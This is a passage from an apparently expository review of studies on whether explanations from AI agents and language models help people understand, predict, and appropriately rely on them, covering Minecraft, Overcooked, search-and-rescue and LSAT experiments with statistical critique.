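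The first video affected people's attitudes too. Half of the participants saw the car crash at the end, and the others saw it reach the finish line, though the same policy had produced both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the explainable agent but could predict its moves as well as the others.

A person wrote this policy, so the experiment tests a way of displaying learned policies on a policy that was not learned. It also measures only understanding, and someone who can predict that the car will change lanes must still judge whether changing lanes is the right decision.

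### An assistant on the building site

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) measured both understanding and team performance. In the game Minecraft, a software assistant collected resources and crafted some of the parts while a person built a house from 89 objects. The researchers designed the assistant's policy by hand as a stand-in for a learned one, using one small tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose the assistant's next action.

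In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short status phrase taken from the end of the tree's current path, and the trees themselves with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked questions about the three levels of situation awareness. The explanations didn't help people perceive the current situation, since they could already see both players' screens. Both types helped people understand the assistant's decisions, and the trees also helped them predict what it would do next.

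The tree improved people's understanding of the assistant but did not produce the fastest teams. In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the assistant under each of the same conditions. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices according to how fast they had built a house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. The tree gave them no such benefit, and they were significantly slower with it than with the phrase. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display included the assistant's guess about their own actions.

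Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful assistant would do, so the explanations took up their attention and gave them little new information. That seems likely, although the researchers split participants into experts and novices after looking at the data, and each group was small. Even the "novices" had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so the results may not apply to real beginners.

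Both experts and novices rated the assistant as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its tree. In the group that saw only the tree for the assistant's own actions, people also trusted it more than when it gave no explanation. The assistant followed the same policy throughout. However, the explanations slowed the team down, at least for experts.

### When the kitchen won't wait

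In the scouting game, the person has time to read an explanation because the building doesn't change in the meantime. In a fast shared task, the work continues while the person reads, so an explanation helps only if it saves more time than it takes to read and understand.

Showing the explanation between rounds avoids this distraction. Paleja, Chang and colleagues did this in 2024 with 50 people in five equal groups, who played four rounds of Overcooked in each kitchen. Some saw the agent's learned tree after each round, while others played with the same agent without seeing it. Seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit, so distraction can't be the whole problem. After pruning, one tree had only two possible endings and the other had three, and people may have worked out such simple policies just by playing.

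Another group could edit the tree between rounds. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, they scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it. This makes sense if the agent's behaviour was the main obstacle, because seeing the tree doesn't change how the agent acts. The neural-network partner, which came with no explanation, still outscored the unedited trees in both kitchens. With ten people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree.

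In the most recent test, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) explained a learned policy during play. Their Overcooked agent has an upper level that chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and a lower level that chooses the movements. A program can put the current subtask into a template sentence without fitting a separate tree. The sentence is faithful because the subtask directs the agent's movements, but it describes what the agent is doing rather than why.

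In a pilot test, constant messages overwhelmed people. The final version gave messages only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent changed subtasks, and at most once every six seconds. That still allows up to 14 messages in an 80-second session. If each one takes a second of attention, they take up more than a sixth of the session.

Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, played four sessions each. Fourteen received no messages, 14 received written messages and 10 heard spoken ones. Those without messages averaged 125 points and those with messages 114, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.136). People with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087).

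Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But the group with messages may have improved faster mainly because it started lower. If each group improved steadily, the averages imply that scores rose from about 100 to about 128 points with messages, and from about 118 to 132 without them. The messages could have distracted people at first and then become easier to use or ignore. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

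The task kept people's eyes busy, and some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment. The spoken messages were hard to miss, but scores and reported workload didn't differ significantly between the speech and text groups. People who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the text group and 4.7 for people who got no messages.

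The researchers think this happened because a spoken intention sounds like a commitment. The agent reconsiders its subtask at every time step, so it could announce that it was fetching an onion and then do something else. One participant in the text group noticed that the agent repeatedly did this. Each message was true when the agent gave it, but people took it as a prediction of what the agent would do. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between browsers, may also have contributed, and the spoken group was small.

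### Several robots and no shared clock

Explaining a team of learned agents is harder because each agent has its own policy and may not know what the others are doing. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) start from records of the order in which each robot completed its tasks. Their program links each task to the next one in the same robot's record, joins the records wherever robots shared a task, and removes redundant links. The resulting diagram shows which tasks came before others.

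Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and then helps robot 2 rescue a victim, while robot 3 puts out a fire. The records show that the rubble was cleared before the rescue, but without a shared clock, they don't show whether the fire was put out before it too. If someone asks when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim, the program compares many such diagrams to find what distinguishes the moments when the rescue happens from those when it doesn't. It might answer that the robots must clear the rubble first and may also need to put out the fire. It can also explain why robots didn't do a task and what they do after one.

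These answers describe regularities in the robots' behaviour, not the workings of their policies. If the robots happened to clear the rubble before every recorded rescue, the program could report clearing it as a requirement even if they would have rescued the victim without doing so. Including uncertain conditions can also make an answer too long to use. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to one question about timing contained no certain conditions and 153 possible ones.

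Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the answers to questions on another 21, using smaller examples. They compared both with methods adapted from work on single agents. People answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older kind, a large difference of nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.96). The gains from the new answers were more than two standard deviations for each type of question, partly because the older method couldn't express uncertainty about the order of tasks, and some of the test questions depended on it.

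People also rated the new answers as more trustworthy, but rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. They never worked with the robots or had to decide whether to rely on them.

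## Do generated explanations convey an agent's behaviour as well as human-written ones?

The tree paths and template sentences in these experiments are easy to trace back to an agent's policy, but they often read like lists of conditions. A person who had watched the agent would probably leave out most of the conditions and say what the agent was trying to do. Several research groups have built programs that write explanations in this more natural style, and some have compared them with human-written text.

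An explanation in this style usually gives a plausible reason for the action, but it may not be faithful to how the agent actually chose it. Suppose the scouting robot calls the café safe because its camera detected no gunman. An explanation that mentions the clear exit and the customers sitting outside might sound just as plausible, even if the robot's policy doesn't refer to exits or customers. Someone who sees only the verdict and the explanation can judge whether it is plausible, but has almost no way to check whether it is faithful.

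### Reasons from people who played the game

One early approach was to train a program on the reasons people gave for their own actions. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, asked 60 people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player gave a reason for it aloud. Speech recognition software turned the reason into text, which the player could correct. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes an earlier phase of the project, in which 12 players supplied only 225 pairs and the researchers used these to construct artificial sentences for training.

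The researchers then trained a neural network, of a type common in machine translation, to turn the state of the game and the latest move into the kind of sentence a player would say.

In a test of the network, 128 people watched five videos of single moves, each with three reasons for the move: the best one any player had given, which three researchers had chosen unanimously; one generated by the network; and one picked at random from the players' collection. People rated how far each reason justified the move, helped them understand it, sounded human and gave them confidence in the frog's ability. They rated the best human reasons significantly higher than the generated ones, and the generated ones significantly higher than the random ones.

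The random reasons were also written by people, but for other moves. Generated reasons that fitted the situation therefore beat human ones that didn't, so the result depended on more than whether a person or a program wrote the reason. The comparison also put the network at a disadvantage, because its reasons were compared with the best human reason for each move instead of a typical one.

These ratings measure only plausibility. Human players made all the moves in the videos, so there was no agent's policy for the generated reasons to be faithful to. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons needn't reveal how an agent decides, and they accept less accuracy in exchange for speed and readability. Even with a real agent, a network trained this way would learn what people say about such moves, which may have little to do with how the agent chooses them.

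A second experiment suggests that people may prefer the less faithful explanation. One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which was all that a reinforcement-learning agent needed to play well. The other received the whole screen. Of the people who compared the two, 48 said the whole-screen reasons gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 said the opposite. They felt these reasons showed more planning and awareness. Ehsan and Riedl point out, however, that the whole-screen version could draw on information the agent wasn't considering.

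A later comparison used explanations generated from the agent's own planning. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes CEMA, a method for explaining the actions of a simulated self-driving car. The program simulates 100 variations of a traffic scene and separates those in which the car made the move being explained from those in which it didn't. If the trips with a lane change are faster on average, the program gives saving time as the reason for changing lanes. It also looks for behaviour by other cars that predicts the move, such as a car ahead slowing to turn right, and then states the result in a simple sentence.

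The human explanations came from people who had only watched videos of the four scenes. The researchers picked 25 good ones for each scene and mixed them with five from CEMA, and 200 other people rated a sample. Ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly overall. According to the published coefficients, the generated explanations averaged 3.31 out of 5 and the human ones 3.15 when the generated ones were marked in bold. Without the marking, both averaged about 3.1. The paper's text attributes CEMA's advantage to the unmarked condition, which doesn't fit these coefficients. The raters hadn't seen the car's planning either, so they could rate a plausible guess as highly as an accurate report.

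### From a policy to a paragraph

Zhang, Guo and their colleagues developed a method that derives the reasons for an explanation from the agent's behaviour and uses a language model to word them. They introduced it in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) and *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), and tested it further in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Their main setting is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. People watch the two agents but don't work with them.

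The method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. A tree trained only on the agent's own runs would not have learned how to act in situations that its own mistakes lead to. In the later papers, the program lets the partly trained tree choose actions, records what the original agent would have done in the resulting situations, and adds these examples to the training data.

When someone asks for an explanation of an action, the program follows the tests in the tree that lead to that action and turns each one into a short statement. It then gives this path to a language model, along with the action, a description of the game, an account of what the path means and three sample explanations by a human expert. The language model then writes the explanation, so the generated text partly imitates an expert's.

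The language model mainly selects and interprets facts from the tree's path. In one sample path, the tree tests 32 facts, mostly that a room has no rubble or that a particular agent isn't there. A template would print all 32. In the sample explanation, the expert uses only a few and infers that the engineer is moving east to reach a room with rubble, a purpose the path doesn't include.

The explanation can therefore go wrong if the tree is a poor copy of the agent or if the language model misreads the path. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, 78% in Pac-Man, and 75% in a small world where the agent had to find a red ball. The program gives no explanation when the tree and the agent choose different actions. This avoids some false explanations but leaves some actions unexplained, and these may well be the unusual ones that people most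 want to understand. The tree may also choose the same action as the agent for a different reason, as with the network that judged buildings by their dark windows.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee faithfulness, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict the behaviour of pets by attributing motives to them, and this often works even when the motives are only roughly right. This defence is reasonable for ordinary behaviour but less convincing for an agent's errors, because a rough account of what usually drives the agent is most likely to fail when the agent does something odd.

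### One move that fits two strategies

A language model can write a convincing explanation from the action and the scene alone. To test whether the tree adds anything, the researchers used moves that have more than one sensible explanation. For example, the engineer might move east, towards both a room with rubble and an unexplored room. An engineer following a "rescue" strategy clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while one following a "search" strategy explores every room first. Both would move east, but their next moves would differ.

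The path helps to distinguish the searching engineer from the rescuing engineer, because most of its tests are about whether rooms have been explored for the first and about rubble for the second. The researchers also tried giving the language model a sample of the agent's earlier situations and actions instead of the path, or neither. An expert then checked by hand whether each explanation identified the real strategy. Each figure in the first two rows is based on 20 explanations.

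| Agent's real strategy | Given the tree path | Given observed moves | Given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, for moves that fit both strategies | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, for moves that fit both strategies | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route that ignores rubble and victims | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 apparently treated the agents as if they were trying to rescue people as quickly as possible. Its explanations therefore looked fairly good when this was true, but were wrong about the strategy nearly every time when it was false. Even the wrong explanations would have sounded sensible to anyone who assumed the agents were trying to be quick.

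The researchers had programmed the strategies themselves, so they knew the right answers and could test whether the explanations were faithful, which the Frogger study could not do. But testing programmed strategies doesn't show how well the method explains a policy that an agent has learned. The language model also had help from three sample explanations, which included one for each strategy. No such sample would be available for an agent that misbehaves in a way nobody expected.

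Path-based explanations also have limits. For the ambiguous moves by searching agents, they gave the right strategy 90% of the time but the agent's exact goal only 35% of the time. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, the language model correctly predicted the next move from its path-based explanation in only 40% of cases, compared with 75% when it had used observed moves. A path covers only what matters for the current action, so it contains little about what the agent will do afterwards.

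The poor results for observed moves may be partly due to the technology of the time, since only five examples fitted into the prompt in the first 2023 paper. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave a newer language model descriptions of 50 complete runs and asked it to summarise the agent's whole policy. According to one summary, the agent usually took 15 to 25 steps to unlock a door, and its actual average was about 20. Another described how an agent sometimes made unnecessary turns when obstacles were close together.

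Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with those of six experts in reinforcement learning and found substantial agreement. In a separate study, people preferred the generated summaries to video highlights of the agent and identified the agent at least as well from the summaries. So a language model can describe an agent's habits well if it is given enough examples of them, but the description may not explain those habits. In the search-and-rescue tests, GPT-4 correctly predicted the fixed-route agent's next action from its observed moves 65% of the time, but never gave the right reason for the action.

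### Predicting the agent's next move

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people. Twenty-nine university students watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation of its latest move and then predicted the next move again. The explanation was the path-based text, a text generated from observed moves, a template that printed the path, or a text written by a human expert.

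People predicted significantly better with the path-based text than with the template, the text based on observed moves, or no explanation. The researchers report each advantage as an odds ratio. For someone who predicts correctly 30% of the time (odds of 3 to 7), an odds ratio of 4 would raise accuracy to about 63%, and a ratio of 14 to about 86%.

The paper gives the same three ratios twice but doesn't match them to the same comparisons:

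| Path-based text compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Text based on observed moves | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before each prediction with one, so that comparison should have about four times as much data as the others and the most precise estimate. The ratio of 14.2 has the smallest standard error of the three.

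According to the main text, people did worse with a template than with no explanation, but according to the appendix, the template helped, though less than the path-based text. In both versions, people did no better with the text based on observed moves than with no explanation, and possibly did worse, as one would expect if that text often described the wrong strategy.

The comparison with no explanation may also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because people always predicted first without an explanation and then with one. They might have improved a little anyway, having already thought about the situation once. The comparisons between texts don't have this problem.

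### Ten to six

The difference in accuracy between the path-based text and the expert's was not significant (p = 0.455), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that their explanations perform on a par with those of human experts.

That conclusion is too strong. The test uses only pairs of predictions in which one text led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, and there were only 16 of these. The published p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, although the paper doesn't report which text did better. With 16 pairs, the difference would have been significant only if the split had been at least 13 to 3. If one text were better and led to the right answer in 70% of such pairs in the long run, a study of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

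A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a large one. With a split of ten to six, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 85%. The same proportions in a study ten times as large, a split of 100 to 60, would have been strong evidence that one text was better. To show that two kinds of explanation are about equally good, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

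*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) has the same problem. Das, Banerjee and Chernova studied a simulated robot that sometimes failed to pick up an object or carry it across a room. They wrote several kinds of explanation by hand. The best kind gave both the robot's last successful action and the cause of the failure, for example that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something was hiding it. They then trained a neural network to generate explanations of this kind from the robot's data.

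In the final experiment, 41 people in three groups tried to identify the cause of each failure and choose a solution. Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the cause. The hand-written and generated explanations did not differ significantly on either task, and Das and colleagues describe them as "just as effective", but each group had only 12 to 15 people. For choosing a solution, the hand-written explanations were significantly better than none (p = 0.038) and the generated ones narrowly weren't (p = 0.060). The two kinds scored almost the same on this task, so the difference in significance is little evidence that hand-written explanations are better.

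The similarity isn't surprising, because the researchers had trained the network to reproduce their own sentences. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the hand-written sentence exactly, so whenever the network was right, both groups read the same words. The experiment therefore in effect tested how much harm the network's mistakes did. Ten versions of the network averaged about 82% accuracy in an office that wasn't used in training, which would mean about two wrong explanations in 12 failures. But the researchers chose the best of the ten by its results in the same 12 office scenes that participants saw, so its explanations were probably more accurate than they would be in another office.

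Still, this experiment isolates authorship better than most, because both kinds of explanation had the same content, format and timing. As one would roughly expect, its result suggests that people do about equally well with the same sentence whether a person or a program produces it, and the difficult part is producing the right sentence for the situation.

### Which explanation do people prefer?

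The three papers by Zhang and colleagues also compare people's preferences, and the results changed over time.

| Study | Participants | Path-based text or expert's text | Path-based text or text based on observed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2023 paper | 32 | No preference for the expert | Not compared |
| Second 2023 paper | 40 | No preference for the expert | Preferred the path-based text |
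| 2025 paper | 29 | Preferred the expert | No significant preference |

In the first study, 32 people compared explanations of ten actions and chose the more helpful one in each pair. They preferred the language model's text to a template, but did not prefer the expert's text to the language model's. The second study, with 1,106 answers, also found no preference for the expert's text. In a 2025 study, people clearly preferred the expert's explanations (p < 0.001), although their predictions did not differ significantly between the two texts.

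It isn't clear why the results changed. In the 2025 study, participants rated their preference on a five-point scale and marked any errors in both explanations before comparing them, which may have made them read more carefully. The studies also used different participants and small samples of actions, so a few especially good or bad explanations could have changed the results in either direction. The 2025 result is a reason not to treat the earlier ones as proof that language models had caught up with experts, but it isn't conclusive either.

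In the second 2023 study, the expert knew how the agents behaved, while the language model had only the path. A preference for the expert's text might therefore reflect better information rather than better writing.

Preferences in the 2025 study are a poor guide to which explanations are useful. People liked the text based on observed moves about as much as the path-based text, although it helped them much less to predict what the agent would do. In interviews afterwards, some said they liked an explanation even though they knew it didn't match the agent's strategy, because it would have been plausible for an agent with another strategy.

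Ratings by language models can be misleading as well. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had a program learn a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit and then tried to teach the strategy to people. The best test comes closest to halving the number of possible fault locations. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits.

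Several language models turned the learned strategy into explanations, and other models rated these above hand-written templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. But people who read the generated explanations did no better than people who learned from examples alone. Short explanations by an expert helped only people who had performed better at the start. Ai and colleagues think the generated explanations were too complex for the task. They describe their results as exploratory, and people in the study were learning to do a task themselves, not judging an agent. Still, the mismatch between the models' ratings and people's performance casts doubt on evaluations that use language models as judges, including some by Zhang and colleagues.

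One advantage of generated explanations over fixed text is that people can ask questions about them. One person asked, for example, why the medic had ignored a victim in another room. The generated answer was that the victim didn't appear in the path, so either the medic's observations had left the victim out or the medic hadn't considered the victim when choosing its move, which might be a flaw. Ten people tried asking such questions in the second 2023 study, and found it helpful when the agents explored first, but not when the agents rescued victims straight away, as people had expected them to.

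### False statements that nobody notices

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In the second 2023 paper, 0% to 15% of the path-based explanations contained false statements or reasoning, depending on the agent's strategy and situation. Among explanations generated without a path or any observed moves, 12% to 60% did.

In that study, people saw explanations based on observed moves, and half of these explanations contained something false. People's preferences were about the same whether or not the explanation was accurate, so either they didn't notice the false statements or they didn't mind them.

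The 2025 study asked participants to mark anything incorrect. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements. But the estimate is very imprecise. People had 1.6 times the odds of marking an explanation when it contained an error, with a 95% confidence interval, implied by the standard error, from about 0.3 to 10. The participants may have been very poor at finding errors or fairly good at it. Together with the earlier finding, this is a good reason not to rely on people to catch errors, but it is weak evidence that they never can.

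Readers may miss these errors because they often make the same mistake as the language model. Zhang and colleagues noticed that both often assumed the agents would go straight for rubble and victims, so an explanation that wrongly gives a searching agent this motive confirms what the reader already believed. In an example from the 2025 study's training material, the medic's move west is wrongly explained as an attempt to rescue a victim. The error only becomes visible when the medic walks past the victim without stopping, so a teammate who has to act before then would have no sign that anything was wrong.

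People seem to judge explanations better when they can check the facts. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), participants read generated explanations of how software behaves near the boundary between two kinds of input. One explanation contained an invented statement, and participants rated it markedly lower. They could compare the explanation with the test case itself, whereas someone standing outside a building can't check what is inside.

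### Confidence without understanding

None of these comparisons measured whether people's trust was calibrated. The Frogger study measured participants' confidence in the agent but didn't have them accept or reject its advice. The studies by Zhang and colleagues measured understanding and preferences. Das and colleagues showed people a robot that had already failed, so they didn't need to decide whether to rely on it.

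In the study of self-driving cars, people who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations gave ratings about 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale than those who answered beforehand, a small but significant difference. Because everyone read both kinds of explanation, the experiment can't show which kind raised trust. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that the generated ones may be more effective, because people who rated them highly also trusted self-driving cars more, while ratings of the human-written ones showed no such relation. But people who already liked self-driving cars may have rated the generated explanations more generously.

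Higher confidence is a poor substitute for understanding, because explanations can make people surer of their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate. In a more recent experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

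That combination could lead to over-trust in a human-agent team. If a language model is given only the scout's verdict, its explanations would be no more useful at the door than the two-sensor message, but they might be considerably more persuasive.

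## Do explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers?

Researchers have tested for over-trust most directly with AI that gives advice instead of acting. A person reads a question, sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and then gives a final answer. The researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can report how often people accept its correct answers (the agreement rate) and how often people reach the right answer when the AI's is wrong (the recovery rate).

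In these tasks the AI only gives advice, so they aren't full teamwork. People don't have to coordinate with it, and a mistake on one question rarely affects the next. But deciding whether to accept its advice resembles the decision the scouting robot's teammate faces at each door.

### Why early explanations looked successful

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in them was usually much better at the task than the people were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collects several examples. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time. Anything that made people follow this AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it improved their understanding.

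Later researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were closer in ability. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People's own predictions were right 65% of the time and the AI's 75%. After making each prediction, people could switch to the AI's. Those who saw the AI's confidence switched more often when it was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at all confidence levels.

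The confidence figure improved calibration, but it didn't make the final predictions more accurate. People found the AI's doubtful cases difficult too, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so they had little to gain from rejecting its doubtful answers. In a follow-up, people saw a bar chart of how much each fact (such as age or occupation) had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on when they switched, but only nine people saw it.

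Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test in which 1,626 people judged beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. People and the AI together did better than either alone. But explanations added no significant benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence, because they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy.

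The type of explanation may matter less than expected. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people advice on common-sense questions about imaginary characters. They compared seven kinds of explanation, including decision trees, similar past cases and probabilities, with no explanation. None significantly changed people's accuracy, their reported trust or how often they followed right or wrong advice.

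The researchers wrote all of these explanations by hand, so the study compares formats, not human and machine authorship. They also made each explanation consistent with the agent's answer, even for the five of the 14 main questions where the answer was wrong. Participants therefore could not detect a wrong answer by looking for a mismatch between the answer and its explanation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right, and that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze. Explanations made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers in harder mazes, which took much more effort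 to solve alone, but made no difference in easy ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to use or when a right answer paid more.

### A language model and an exam guide

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's explanations with expert-written ones. Eighty people each answered ten difficult four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of these were right and four were wrong. The participants were split into four groups of 20. One group saw only the model's answers, while the others also saw either the model's explanations, expert-written explanations or the model's stated probability for each option. Participants earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

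| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy | Reported trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | Not reported |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the 60% the model scored by itself. The other groups would, on average, have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

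People's accuracy was 17 points higher with the model's explanations than with the expert ones, mostly because they accepted more of the AI's right answers. The AI was right on six questions in ten, so accuracy is 0.6 times the agreement rate plus 0.4 times the recovery rate. Higher agreement added about 12.5 points and better recovery about 4.5, which means the model's explanations mainly reduced under-trust.

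The evidence on recovery is weaker. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong answers, and the percentages correspond to 38 recoveries with the model's explanations, 29 with the expert ones and 22 with the bare answer. A rough test that treats each decision as independent gives p ≈ 0.15 for the difference between 38 and 29, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between 38 and 22 is less likely to be (p ≈ 0.01). The published test doesn't resolve this, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, 22.30, for both recovery and accuracy. Two different measures would hardly ever produce the same value, so one is probably a copying error.

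A recovery rate also leaves out people who rejected the AI's wrong answer but then chose another wrong one, so the share of wrong answers that people rejected is probably higher. No group answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so some of the recoveries may have come from people who would have answered correctly anyway.

### Who wrote the expert explanations?

Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who had based them on a commercial prep guide for the exam. The guide explained why the right answers were right, and one of the researchers shortened each explanation to at most two sentences. The guide had no explanations for the wrong options, so the researchers wrote those themselves, matching the guide's tone and length.

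This matters most for recovery, because when ChatGPT-5 was wrong, researchers wrote any "expert" explanation of its answer knowing that the answer was wrong. We can therefore learn little from the 36.2% recovery rate about how people respond to a real LSAT expert.

The guide also wasn't written to help anyone judge an AI. A teacher who knew a student might be looking at a wrong answer could explain why the tempting option is wrong. The experiment compared ChatGPT-5's explanations with reused exam material, which is a lower standard than the best explanation a person could write for this purpose.

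The explanations may have differed in content as well as authorship. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, covering what the option stated and how it related to the argument, and showed participants the output unedited. Participants who doubted the AI's choice could therefore read about the alternatives and compare them. The paper doesn't specify whether the expert group saw text about all four options or only about the AI's choice. If that group saw only text about the AI's choice, the extra information in ChatGPT-5's explanations could explain much of the difference between the groups.

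The result is good evidence that these generated explanations helped people more than these hand-written ones, but much weaker evidence that language models explain better than experts.

### The opposite result on visual puzzles

The same researchers got a different result with puzzles that show a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing. They assigned 100 people to five groups, and each person solved ten puzzles by choosing the missing shape from eight options. As before, the AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

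| Shown to participants | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and a language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, and people without any AI scored 24.6%. This time, adding probabilities helped more than adding explanations. People who read explanations recovered from fewer than one in six of the AI's wrong answers.

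Cohen and colleagues think the difference comes from how people work on the two tasks. The LSAT questions are in words, like the explanations, but with the puzzles the reader has to turn sentences back into shapes and positions while keeping the grid in mind. The probabilities also differed in quality. The neural network that solved the puzzles spread its probabilities over several options when it was likely to be wrong, while ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen LSAT answer a very high probability whether or not it was correct.

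This account is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways that could matter just as much. For the puzzles, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explain only the option it selected as best, so participants read nothing about the alternatives. The puzzles also had eight options instead of four, so someone who rejected the AI's answer was less likely to find the right one.

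The two groups in the table also received answers from different programs. Claude supplied the answers with explanations, and the neural network supplied those with probabilities. The researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each condition to keep the number of errors equal. Some of the gap in recovery could therefore be due to differences between the puzzles, or to one program making more convincing mistakes.

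A smaller experiment avoided this problem by comparing each person's answers at three stages. Twenty-seven people solved each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

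In that test, explanations made people surer of themselves but not noticeably better or worse at catching errors. This finding is milder than the researchers' claim that explanations suppress recovery, and perhaps more reliable, though it comes from few people.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance. But in both of their larger experiments, the format with the highest trust rating also produced the highest accuracy among the formats people rated. For the puzzles, that format was the probabilities, which people rated 4.54 for trust, compared with 3.95 for the explanations. The differences in trust weren't statistically significant in either experiment. The smaller experiment supports their conclusion better, because confidence rose while accuracy didn't.

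A simple rule would have been more accurate than any of the formats. It uses the neural network's answer when the network's first choice leads its second by more than ten percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. The researchers calculated that applying this rule to the answers from the group that saw probabilities would have given 69.5% accuracy. The rule depends on useful probabilities, so it wouldn't have worked with ChatGPT-5's nearly constant confidence on the LSAT.

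### Reasons for, reasons against

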